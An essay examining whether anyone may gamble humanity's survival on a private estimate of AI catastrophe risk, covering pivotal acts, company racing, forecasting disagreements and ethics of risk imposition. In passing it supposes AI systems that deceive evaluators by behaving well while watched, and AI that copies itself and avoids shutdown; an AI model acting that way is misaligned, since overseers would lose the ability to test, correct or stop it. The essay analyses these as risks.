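# The moral legitimacy of staking humanity's survival on a private estimate of AI risk

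## What the gamble is and who would take it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Most of the concern is that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at almost every cognitive task, could be misaligned, pursuing goals that its makers and users did not intend. People who study the problem often state how likely they think such a catastrophe is, a figure called their doom estimate, or p(doom).

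Some people who estimate a very high chance of AI catastrophe have concluded that a desperate gamble would be worth taking, even one that might itself kill everyone, because the alternative looks worse. Whether they are right depends partly on how dangerous AI really is, and partly on the moral and political question of whether a person, a company or a government may stake everyone's life on its own estimate without their agreement. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for an act that exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Here, the actor is the party that decides on the gamble, and the exposed are everyone whose life it puts at stake, about eight billion people including the actor.

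An AI model's behaviour comes from automated training rather than from developers writing it out line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that this training sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights, and that nobody can say with certainty how the resulting model would act in situations unlike its training. So an actor who builds a very powerful AI cannot confirm that it is safe by inspecting it. Meanwhile, AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models). He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this had drastically sped up progress since about that summer, and that it could outrun anyone's ability to control the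 systems.

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Scher and colleagues report that Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. They also report a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, the outcome will be as bad as extinction. People who favour a desperate gamble usually have much higher estimates.

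### The argument from pessimism

In steps, their reasoning goes like this:

1. If the actor does nothing, AI will very probably cause an existential catastrophe.
2. If the actor takes the gamble, an existential catastrophe is less probable, though perhaps still quite likely.
3. So the gamble lowers everyone's risk.
4. So the actor may take it.

The probability in premise 1 is the default risk. If the actor puts it at 90%, and the risk with the gamble at 50%, then by those estimates the gamble raises everyone's chance of surviving from 10% to 50%, and it is hard to see who would complain. This judges the gamble ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Judged ex post, by what happens to each person, a failed gamble leaves everyone dead, possibly years before anything else would have killed them.

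Nearly everything rides on the default risk, and a little algebra shows how much. Take an act that has probability *a* of killing everyone directly. If it does not, it removes the danger from other people's AI with probability *w*; otherwise the default risk *d* stands as before. The total risk with the gamble is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*d*

which is lower than *d* whenever *a* is less than *wd* / (1 − (1 − *w*)*d*). Give the act an even chance of working. An actor who puts the default risk at 90% comes out ahead, by this reckoning, even if the act has an 80% chance of killing everyone (the limit is about 82%). For an actor who puts the default risk at 10%, the limit is about 5%. The machine and the plan are the same in both cases; the two actors differ only in their opinion of what will happen otherwise.

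A critic can challenge premises 1 and 2 by asking whose probability counts, since both numbers come from the actor. Asking how anyone could seek permission also bears on premise 1, though less obviously. "If the actor does nothing" covers both a world in which every developer races ahead and one in which governments agree to stop, so a workable way of consulting people might itself lower the default risk that the gamble is supposed to beat.

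Someone could also accept the numbers and still reject the step from 3 to 4. That step needs an unstated premise, roughly that an actor is entitled to do something to people if it lowers their risk. Those who think people have a right not to be exposed will deny this, as will those who think that imposing a risk requires the consent of the people exposed or a decision by someone with authority over them. Some people might also reasonably object to the step, since a lower risk by the actor's estimate may or may not answer a given person's complaint. Defenders of the conclusion can appeal to emergency when there is no time to ask those exposed.

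### A drastic act to stop everyone else

The gamble comes in two forms. In one, an actor deploys a superhuman AI that nobody has been able to verify, in order to stop others from building a worse one. Such a plan is usually called a pivotal act, meaning a single drastic act, usually done with a powerful AI, that is meant to stop anyone from building a catastrophic one. The term was originally broader. *Pivotal act*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines it as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers were using it for events that ensure a good outcome or make one much more likely. Enhancing human intelligence far beyond its present range might qualify, but curing cancer does not.

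That older definition requires a pivotal act to turn out well, so an actor can only attempt one, with some chance of causing the catastrophe instead. This is why the words "meant to" matter in the narrower definition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case for needing such an act in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that once the leading developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, others will catch up, perhaps five of them within two years. If the leader holds back, or builds something too weak to be dangerous, the others will carry on. So somebody has to use an early AI for one very large task that stops them. His usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips that AI developers depend on. He thought an AI able to do that could also kill everyone, and that no act was both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to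 work. Nor could anyone learn by trial and error, because at that level of capability the first serious failure would kill everyone.

He added that he did not actually advocate burning GPUs. The example was a mild overestimate of the power required, and he was frank that his denial depended on this: otherwise it would be "the minimal pivotal task and hence correct answer". (Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, preferred a change spread across many institutions to any single actor's act.)

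In the same text, Yudkowsky wrote "I'll take it" about the prospect of someone getting a powerful AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) to carry out a pivotal engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than one billion people.

The context softens this somewhat. He was explaining how little he asked of alignment research, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, and he thought the field was not on course to achieve even that. He thought almost all the difficulty was in getting the risk below near-certain death for everyone, and that a developer who managed that could probably get it under 5% with slightly more effort. He was setting a standard for research at a time when no such AI was available. But he was still stating what odds he would accept with other people's lives, and read literally, his statement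 is very permissive because it sets no limit on the chance of killing several hundred million.

That was in 2022, and MIRI changed direction the following year. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute's new chief executive, Bourgon (2024), listed among its objectives an agreement between the major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have since drafted such an agreement.

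MIRI grew more pessimistic about alignment, but it put its effort into a halt. A high doom estimate supports a gamble only if the gamble is the best remaining way to reduce the risk, and the four steps of the argument compare it only with doing nothing.

### Building it because rivals will

The other form of the gamble is less dramatic and much closer to current practice. A company builds AI that it considers dangerous because it expects rivals to build it anyway and believes the world is safer with the company in the race. Anthropic calls this "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its account of how its AI model should behave. It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Scher and colleagues attribute to Elon Musk of xAI a similar belief that the race would happen even without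 him.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest version. Anthropic was founded on the idea that its existence could lower the total risk from AI, because it would develop safety methods that others could copy and make responsible practice an advantage in hiring and sales. Amodei admits a tension, since a company at the front has more influence over the others but also speeds them all up. This is premise 2 with a company in place of the pivotal act. Not everyone at Anthropic accepted this reasoning, and an employee who resigned in September 2026 accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

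A pivotal act would be one decision, probably on one day. A company in the race makes a long series of smaller decisions, and the risks add up. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates this with what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a Faust parameter, the highest extinction probability at which a person would still let AI development continue. Aaronson's own figure is 2%. If companies treated 2% as acceptable for each new model separately, Häggström points out, a few dozen releases would leave humanity more likely extinct than alive. (With independent risks, it takes 35.)

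The default risk in a race is also somewhat circular. Each company takes its rivals' behaviour as given and asks whether its own participation helps. But the rivals may be reasoning the same way, so each company's default risk comes partly from the other companies' gambles. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem. An outsider who carries out a pivotal act is at least responding to a danger that other people created.

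Amodei rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, calls a halt to development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that the risk can become very small without slowing down for many years, and thinks this would probably require an international deal because the American lead over China is far shorter than that. They disagree about what is feasible, but both treat the default risk as dependent on people's choices, including those of the company estimating it. This makes it hard for the company to cite that risk as a reason why it has no choice.

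### Justified and legitimate

Even if the estimates are right and the gamble would lower everyone's risk, there is still the question of who may decide to take it. Suppose your neighbour, a retired doctor, notices over several weeks that you have the signs of a treatable illness. Without telling you, she puts a safe, correct dose of the right drug in your coffee, and you recover. You are better off, but you would still have a serious complaint, because the decision was not hers to make.

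An act is justified if the balance of moral reasons supports it. It is legitimate if the decision came from someone entitled to make it for the people affected. The neighbour may have had good reasons for the treatment, but she had no standing to impose it. The two can come apart in the other direction too: if she had told you, and you had foolishly refused the drug, your refusal would have been a mistake and entirely yours to make. (Had she found you unconscious on the path, most people would judge her differently, which is why emergencies need separate treatment.)

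Even if every number in the argument from pessimism is correct, the argument bears mainly on whether the gamble is justified. Häggström illustrates this limit with a taxi driver who, held up by a rising bridge, asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, to save five minutes. The idea is terrible, and they decline. But Häggström notes that the driver did ask them, whereas the head of an AI company deciding on a release has asked almost none of the eight billion people concerned.

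He also recalls the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. The Manhattan Project's physicists thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but some uncertainty remained when those in charge went ahead. The written report, dated the following year, still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The physicists were right, but the success of the test did not settle whether a wartime weapons project was entitled to run that risk for everyone on the planet.

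### What irreversibility changes

People impose risks on one another all the time without asking, whether by driving or by running chemical plants and hospitals. This is tolerable partly because, afterwards, courts award damages, insurers pay, regulators rewrite the rules, voters remove officials, and sometimes people go to prison. Because so much can be put right later, societies can be fairly relaxed about requiring permission beforehand.

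If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to correct the mistake, compensate the victims or punish the actor, so any check on the actor has to come before the act. Scher and colleagues distinguish the loss of control to AI from other large dangers, such as AI-assisted war or surveillance, because they think humanity could probably survive those. The threat of punishment also doesn't restrain someone who expects to die along with everyone else if things go wrong. An actor may offer that shared fate as proof of sincerity, and it may well be, but a sincere actor still needs the agreement of the other people whose lives are at risk.

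Experience is also a poor guide here. Only survivors can look back on a gamble with human survival, so every such gamble on record will have turned out well, however reckless it was.

The pessimist can also appeal to irreversibility in reply. The catastrophe in premise 1 is just as permanent as the one the gamble might cause, and if the default risk really is 90%, somebody else's AI could kill everyone during any month spent asking permission. The strength of this reply depends on the 90% estimate, which so far only the actor has vouched for.

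## Whose probability can justify the act

An actor who takes the gamble may have misjudged the default risk, and whether the act was then wrong depends on what a critic measures it against. Derek Parfit separated three standards in his book *On What Matters* (2011), which The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* illustrates with the case of a baby's sweet:

- An act is wrong in the **belief-relative** sense if it would be wrong supposing that the actor's beliefs about the facts were true. A man who snatches a sweet from a baby for his own amusement does wrong in this sense, even if the sweet, unknown to him, is poisonous.
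- An act is wrong in the **evidence-relative** sense if it would be wrong supposing the truth of whatever the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe. A kinder man leaves the baby its sweet although the label says "poisonous to infants". He means well and does wrong in this sense.
- An act is wrong in the **fact-relative** sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the relevant facts. By this standard the man who snatched the poisonous sweet did nothing wrong, since he saved the baby's life.

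The essay also considers a simpler scheme, with one sense of "wrong" and a qualifier such as "given only what she believed". Its defect is that no fact has a fixed moral weight by itself. For example, whether a promise binds someone depends on whether she made it freely. The claim "Given a 95% default risk, the gamble is right" has the same defect, because what the 95% supports depends on other facts, such as whether governments were about to agree to a halt.

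Much of the case for the evidence-relative standard comes from an example of Frank Jackson's. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A would partly relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, and she cannot tell which is which. Obviously she should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not in fact the best drug. Rivera-López and Venezia (2024) note in *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm* that the philosopher Michael Zimmerman once understood obligation in fact-relative terms and later changed his mind. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) he argued that people ought to do what is best in prospect, given their evidence. A pessimist about AI will say that humanity has no safe but imperfect option like drug A, while others think a negotiated halt is one.

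### Mistaken self-defence

Philosophers have argued hardest about these standards in the ethics of self-defence, where a reasonable mistake can kill an innocent person. Suppose a customer reaches for his phone, and a woman with good reason to think he is about to kill her shoots him. Bas van der Vossen holds that someone in the customer's position is liable to be killed, meaning he has lost his right not to be killed, because his conduct gave her sufficient evidence of a threat. Rivera-López and Venezia reply that liability depends on the facts, so the customer kept his right because he threatened nobody. They leave open whether the woman's evidence might still make her act permissible in some contexts.

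Helen Frowe similarly separates permission, which depends on the defender's perspective, from liability, which depends on the facts. Steinhoff, in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"*, objects that a fact-based account of permission can guide action well, and that Frowe's own account keeps an objective element. Strawser (2023), in *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution*, argues that a person who poses a threat becomes liable only by violating the norms that fit that person's own evidence.

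None of these accounts helps the actor much, because they all concern a victim who at least looks like an attacker or who really is endangering someone. The people exposed to the actor's gamble don't look like attackers or threats, and no evidence about AI could make a bus driver in Lima liable to be killed. So good evidence might permit the actor to gamble, or excuse the actor afterwards, but it would not change the rights of the people exposed.

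In another case, a careful driver's car goes out of control and is about to kill a pedestrian. She has acted permissibly given her evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* describes a "culpability account" on which she is therefore not liable to defensive force, but many people find it implausible that the pedestrian is not permitted to defend himself. If they are right, people exposed to a gamble could be entitled to stop it even if the person taking it acted impeccably on the available evidence.

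### Which standard a doom estimate can meet

The problem with the belief-relative standard is that any sincere actor meets it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recalls the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which predicted an apocalypse for 1997. After failing to win political power, its leaders tried to bring the apocalypse about, using chemical weapons among other means. Members expected to be among the chosen few who would survive. Many were well educated, and there is no reason to doubt that they believed the prediction.

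The fact-relative standard has the opposite defect, because nobody can tell beforehand whether an act meets it. A figure like 95% also matters little under this standard, since someone who knew all the facts would know whether other people's AI was going to kill everyone and would not need a probability. The facts would probably stay unknown even afterwards, because if the gamble works and stops everyone else, nobody finds out what their AI would have done.

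An actor who offers "95%" as a reason to act, and not just as a report of their own confidence, is claiming that the available evidence supports a figure close to that. Other people can dispute this claim. If the actor has evidence that others lack, such as results from inside a laboratory, the actor can show it to them.

### The same act on two estimates

Suppose the actor puts the default risk at 95% and the risk with the gamble at 50%. An exposed person also puts the risk with the gamble at 50%, but puts the default risk at 5%. They could agree on the 50% if, for example, the act had an even chance of killing everyone and would otherwise certainly remove the danger from other people's AI. The act would then lower everyone's risk by 45 percentage points on the actor's estimate, but raise it by 45 points on the exposed person's.

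Someone who has to judge between them can give the actor's estimate a weight *q*, and the exposed person's estimate the rest. The default risk is then

0.95*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) = 0.05 + 0.9*q*

and this exceeds 50% only if *q* is more than one half. At a weight of 60%, the default risk comes to 59% and the gamble lowers the risk by 9 points. At 20%, the default risk is 23% and the gamble raises it by 27.

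More generally, suppose the actor puts the default risk at *h*, the other person puts it at *l*, and both put the gamble's risk at *g*. The actor's estimate then needs a weight above (*g* − *l*)/(*h* − *l*). This threshold is lower for a safer gamble. It would be one sixth if the gamble carried a 20% risk and five sixths if it carried an 80% risk.

An actor's estimate might deserve more weight than other people's if the actor has better evidence, a good forecasting record, or an argument that persuades initially unconvinced people. Being in a position to act is not enough to justify the extra weight.

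### How far informed people disagree

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people to forecast dangers to humanity. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The participants then had four months and good incentives to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much. They suspect that people looked to confirm what they already thought, and did so more when events were less likely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated other people's long-run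 forecasts of AI risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had organised the tournament, tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

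The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the short-run forecasts with outcomes on the 38 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. The experts, who were more pessimistic about existential risk, came closer on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Accuracy also had no correlation with forecasters' views of existential risk, so these results don't yet justify giving anyone's risk estimate extra weight. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, which is some reason to distrust any one person's number.

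Recent figures are just as far apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists published estimates of 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy, over 95% from Yudkowsky, 46% from Paul Christiano and 20% from Yoshua Bengio. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds Yann LeCun's estimate of 0%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a figure above 10% in September 2026. In March 2026, the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

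These numbers do not all measure the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton has given two different estimates, and appears at 10–20% in one of these lists and at about 50% in the other. The higher number is his own reading of the arguments, and he reaches the lower one after allowing for the views of other informed people, an adjustment the actor in the example has not yet made.

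Surveys avoid some of these problems but have others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow over the next few years and 10% if it is rapid. In the 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, estimates of the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question from the audience at a Harvard event, who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

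Critics object to the whole practice of estimating AI extinction risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* faults the way these questions are framed. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a University College London team instead asked over 4,000 AI researchers to say in their own words what worried them most, existential threat was not the main answer. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that p(doom) figures have no data behind them and seem more scientific than they are. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports, more charitably, that inside a laboratory a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. But an estimate that mostly expresses uncertainty is a poor basis for an act that makes sense only if the estimate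 is right.

If a judge nevertheless weighed the actor's estimate of 95% against the researchers' mean of 16.2%, the actor's estimate would need about 43% of the total weight for the 50% gamble to lower the risk. The 1,321 researchers who answered that question would share the remaining 57%. A gamble with a 10% risk would lower the risk according to the researchers' mean but raise it according to their median, because a minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up.

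Pessimists can fairly reply that the number of experts on each side is the wrong measure. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. If someone has never encountered an argument, their disagreement is little evidence against it. This reply is weaker against the sceptics in the 2023 project, who spent a median of 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the concerned group, and finished with a risk estimate of 0.12%.

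### The chance that the argument is flawed

An actor may feel entitled to ignore all this, having worked through the argument personally and found it sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what is missing from that attitude. An expert's figure is the probability of a catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound. The probability that matters is

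P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where P(X | A) is the expert's figure, P(¬A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X | ¬A) is the chance of catastrophe if it has one.

In their example, a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and even if it is flawed the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Flaws are not especially rare, either. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors. (A physicist once put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts,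 and no chain of human reasoning is that reliable.)

Ord and colleagues were writing about very low estimates, which this correction raises. They note that it works symmetrically on very high ones and brings them down. Take the actor's 95%, and suppose that the argument for it has a 30% chance of being flawed, in which case the default risk is the exposed person's 5%. The corrected figure is

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.68

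This is the same weighted average as in the two-person example, with *q* as the chance that the actor's argument is sound. To favour the gamble, the actor has to think the whole argument is more likely sound than not. That condition is hard to meet when the argument has many steps. If five independent steps each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59%, and it falls to 44% if each step has an 85% chance.

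The actor can answer that doom might come some other way. If the default risk is still 30% when this argument fails, the argument needs only a 31% chance of being sound. Ord and colleagues point out that two independent arguments for the same conclusion are less likely to both be flawed than either one alone.

The actor's other estimate, the gamble's 50% risk, needs the same correction, which probably raises it. That estimate rests on an argument that the plan will work and that its AI will do as intended. Suppose this argument also has a 30% chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the gamble carries a 95% risk. The corrected risk is then 63.5%. The gamble's advantage shrinks from 45 points to 4.5, and it disappears if each argument has a one in three chance of being flawed. The gamble could also be safer than the actor thinks, but a plan built around an AI that nobody can verify has more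 ways to turn out worse than expected than better.

### Reasons that others can examine

An actor has trouble finding flaws in an argument it already finds convincing, so it has a practical reason to show the argument to other people. Political philosophers add a moral reason. Under the principle they call public justification, anyone who exercises power over other people owes them reasons that those people could accept.

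John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), held that political power is legitimate only when its use fits a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. He thought citizens arguing about fundamental matters should appeal to widely accepted beliefs, ordinary reasoning, and uncontroversial scientific conclusions. An estimate of 95% default risk plainly fails that condition, but so does an estimate of 1%, so the condition counts equally against a developer who presses on because it privately thinks the danger is slight.

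Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), asked whether each member of the public has sufficient reason, by her own standards, to endorse a rule that others would hold her to. Different people may endorse it for different reasons. The test is what people would conclude after a respectable amount of good reasoning, not what they would tell a pollster today. This blocks the reply that the public is merely ignorant. The sceptics studied for eighty hours, which is surely a respectable amount, and still had no reason, by their own standards, to accept a 50% chance of dying.

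Neither philosopher was writing about a single act that might end a society. Their view extends to the gamble if we also accept that people who are owed reasons before the state taxes them are owed reasons at least as good before somebody risks killing them, which seems hard to deny.

It is less clear how much agreement this requires. A statement signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, which Scher and colleagues quote, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in". That standard requires actual agreement. A weaker standard, openness to scrutiny, would require the actor to set out the case for both probabilities in a form that informed people with other starting points can check, and to respond to what they find, even if they still disagree.

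Even the modest version conflicts with the need for secrecy, because a plan to stop every other developer might fail if those developers read it. But an actor can publish the case for a high default risk without the plan, as several pessimists have done in books. The argument that the plan would be safe enough is harder to publish, but the actor could show it to outside reviewers who agree to keep it confidential.

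### If waiting could be fatal

The obvious objection is that the world may end before the review is finished. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how society should treat warnings of disaster, observes that risk managers often have only imprecise and contested probabilities from experts. When a choice is unavoidable, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to use those probabilities. An actor might take this as permission to go ahead on their own estimate, believing it to be the best available.

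The risk of waiting can be roughly estimated. Suppose the actor's 95% is spread evenly over ten years, so that each month carries about a 2.5% chance of catastrophe for those who have survived so far. Suppose also that a three-month review would establish with certainty which estimate is right, and that the gamble would still be available afterwards on the same terms. If the actor is right, the gamble goes ahead three months late and the total risk is about 54%. If the exposed person is right, nobody gambles and the risk stays at 5%. Someone who gives the two estimates equal weight should expect a risk of about 29% with the review, against 50% from acting at once. Even an actor who is 90% confident of its own estimate does slightly better by waiting (49%). A year-long review would still reduce the risk at equal weights, to about 34%, but would raise it to 57% for the 90% confident actor.

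No real review would be that decisive. Four months of argument in the tournament hardly changed anyone's mind, so requiring experts to agree before anyone acts could mean that nobody may ever act. Delay is therefore a strong objection to requiring agreement, but a much weaker one to requiring scrutiny, since reviewers can find a specific mistake, particularly in the argument that the gamble is safe enough, without persuading anyone to take a different view of AI.

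The urgency also depends on the disputed estimate. By the exposed person's figures, a month of waiting carries about a 0.04% chance of catastrophe, not 2.5%. Few doom estimates are new, and someone who has held one for years can hardly claim there was no time to expose it to criticism before gambling.

### Estimates to distrust

A judge who cannot settle the default risk can still ask how the actor arrived at it.

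An estimate that no outsider has reviewed deserves little weight, and review by sympathetic colleagues adds less than it seems to. The worried forecasters in the tournament overestimated how many others shared their worry, and an actor surrounded by people like the Harvard audience could easily mistake 50% for the moderate view. This matters more when many actors could each take the gamble on their own, because the actor with the most extreme estimate tends to decide for everyone.

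A stake in the answer is another bad sign. It is a reason to have someone else check the estimate, but it does not show that the estimate is wrong. A high estimate of the default risk makes an actor's own project look necessary, while a low one makes a profitable product look harmless. Nielsen thinks self-interest is "too glib" as an explanation of the whole disagreement. He notes that many of the worried have given up fortunes and that sceptics want to stay alive as much as anyone. The stake need not be money. The mathematician Timothy Gowers admits that he long resisted thinking about AI risk because he feared it would force responsibilities on him that he would rather avoid. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he wonders how he could look his grandson in the face if he believed in a 30% risk and did nothing.

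The worst sign in a private estimate is that no result would change it. Pessimists can legitimately argue that good behaviour in tests proves little, because a deceptive AI would behave well while people were watching. But if they then treat bad behaviour as confirmation and ignore good behaviour, their estimate no longer responds to evidence and cannot meet an evidence-relative standard. Pessimists can avoid this. The concerned group in the 2023 project agreed that they would worry less if evaluators had still not found certain dangerous abilities by 2030, such as an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. An actor should be able to name in advance a similar result that would bring the default risk below the gamble's own risk. A finding that lowered the default risk from 95% to 80% would not change the decision if the gamble's risk were lower still.

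## Whether people have a right not to be exposed to the risk

Almost everyone agrees that killing an innocent person violates that person's rights. It is harder to say whether risking their death does too. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it also violates someone's rights.

People clearly seem to have a right not to be exposed to a large chance of harm. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbour, the chamber turns out to be empty, and the neighbour never hears of it. Smith (2024) points out in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that this looks like a violation of the neighbour's rights even though it did him no harm. No amount of enjoyment could justify it, a passer-by could have used force to prevent it, and a court could punish the man severely.

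Some philosophers have doubted that a risk harms a person who escapes it. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) recounts Stephen Perry's argument about a toxin that gives a quarter of the men in a workplace a severe lung disease. Each man either has the bodily characteristics that make him vulnerable or lacks them. The 25% risk describes the group and the limits of anyone's knowledge, and it does not itself harm a man who was never going to fall ill. Perry still thinks that exposing people to risk can violate their rights, because they have an interest in the security of their life and health as well as in life and health themselves. If he is right, a gamble with humanity's survival could wrong people even if everyone survived, and the actor could not cite their survival as a defence.

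### The paralysis problem

The simplest answer to Nozick's question, that any chance at all is too much, would make nearly everything people do wrong. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the residents' chance of dying under a car. In Smith's example, a man who makes toast might start a fire that kills his neighbour, with a probability of perhaps one in billions. A right against all risk would forbid both acts. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), in *The paralysis argument*, reach a similar conclusion from the distant effects of everyday acts. Because those effects are large and unforeseeable, the usual moral constraints on doing harm would absurdly require people to do as little as possible.

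Even if the right covered only risks of extinction, it would still forbid ordinary acts. Häggström notes that crossing a street carries some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A few wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He thinks the chance is greater than 10⁻³⁰, and he would not object to an AI model that had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilization.

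So a defensible right has to let some risks through, and an actor may hope that the gamble will be among them.

### Setting a limit

Perhaps the right not to be exposed to a risk applies only above a certain probability, a proposal Judith Jarvis Thomson considered in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). Hansson reports that the most common proposed limits for deadly risks are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. Under any of these limits, an act with a 10% or 50% chance of killing everyone infringes everyone's right.

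Nozick pointed out that people who believe in rights think that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. They recognise no minimum harm, so it is hard to see how they could justify a minimum probability below which imposing a risk violates no rights. Suppose the limit is one in 500,000, and a man playing Russian roulette on his neighbour picks his gun at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The risk to the neighbour is one in 600,000, below the limit, but it still seems outrageous to pull the trigger.

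Smith illustrates another difficulty with an example from the philosopher David McCarthy. A man can secretly dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, giving the neighbour a one in a thousand chance of harm. Or he can dump it in a river with a million people downstream, giving each a one in a million chance. If the limit lies between these figures, only dumping in the pond infringes anybody's rights, even though dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of harming someone.

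A company that puts the chance of its next model killing everyone at one in a million could use a limit in a similar way. Häggström multiplies that chance by eight billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for one technical product. He takes this figure seriously but does not rest his whole case on it, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to notorious puzzles in decision theory.

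Hansson gives another reason to be careful with such averages. They are a good guide to seat belt policy because a region has hundreds of road deaths a year, so chance variation evens out. It can't even out for a single event that might end human life. If eight billion people each ran a separate one in a million risk, about 8,000 of them would die. With the AI model, there is a one in a million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. A defender of limits who handled the river case by counting the risk that at least one person is harmed would therefore still have no objection to the model, because a limit on probability alone is the same whether a failure would kill one person or everyone.

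The one-in-a-million figure is also somebody's estimate. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and finding it empty. He would say he knew it was unloaded, but he could still reasonably refuse to let someone aim it at his head and pull the trigger. Häggström similarly thinks that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. He judges the current risk to be well into double-digit percentages.

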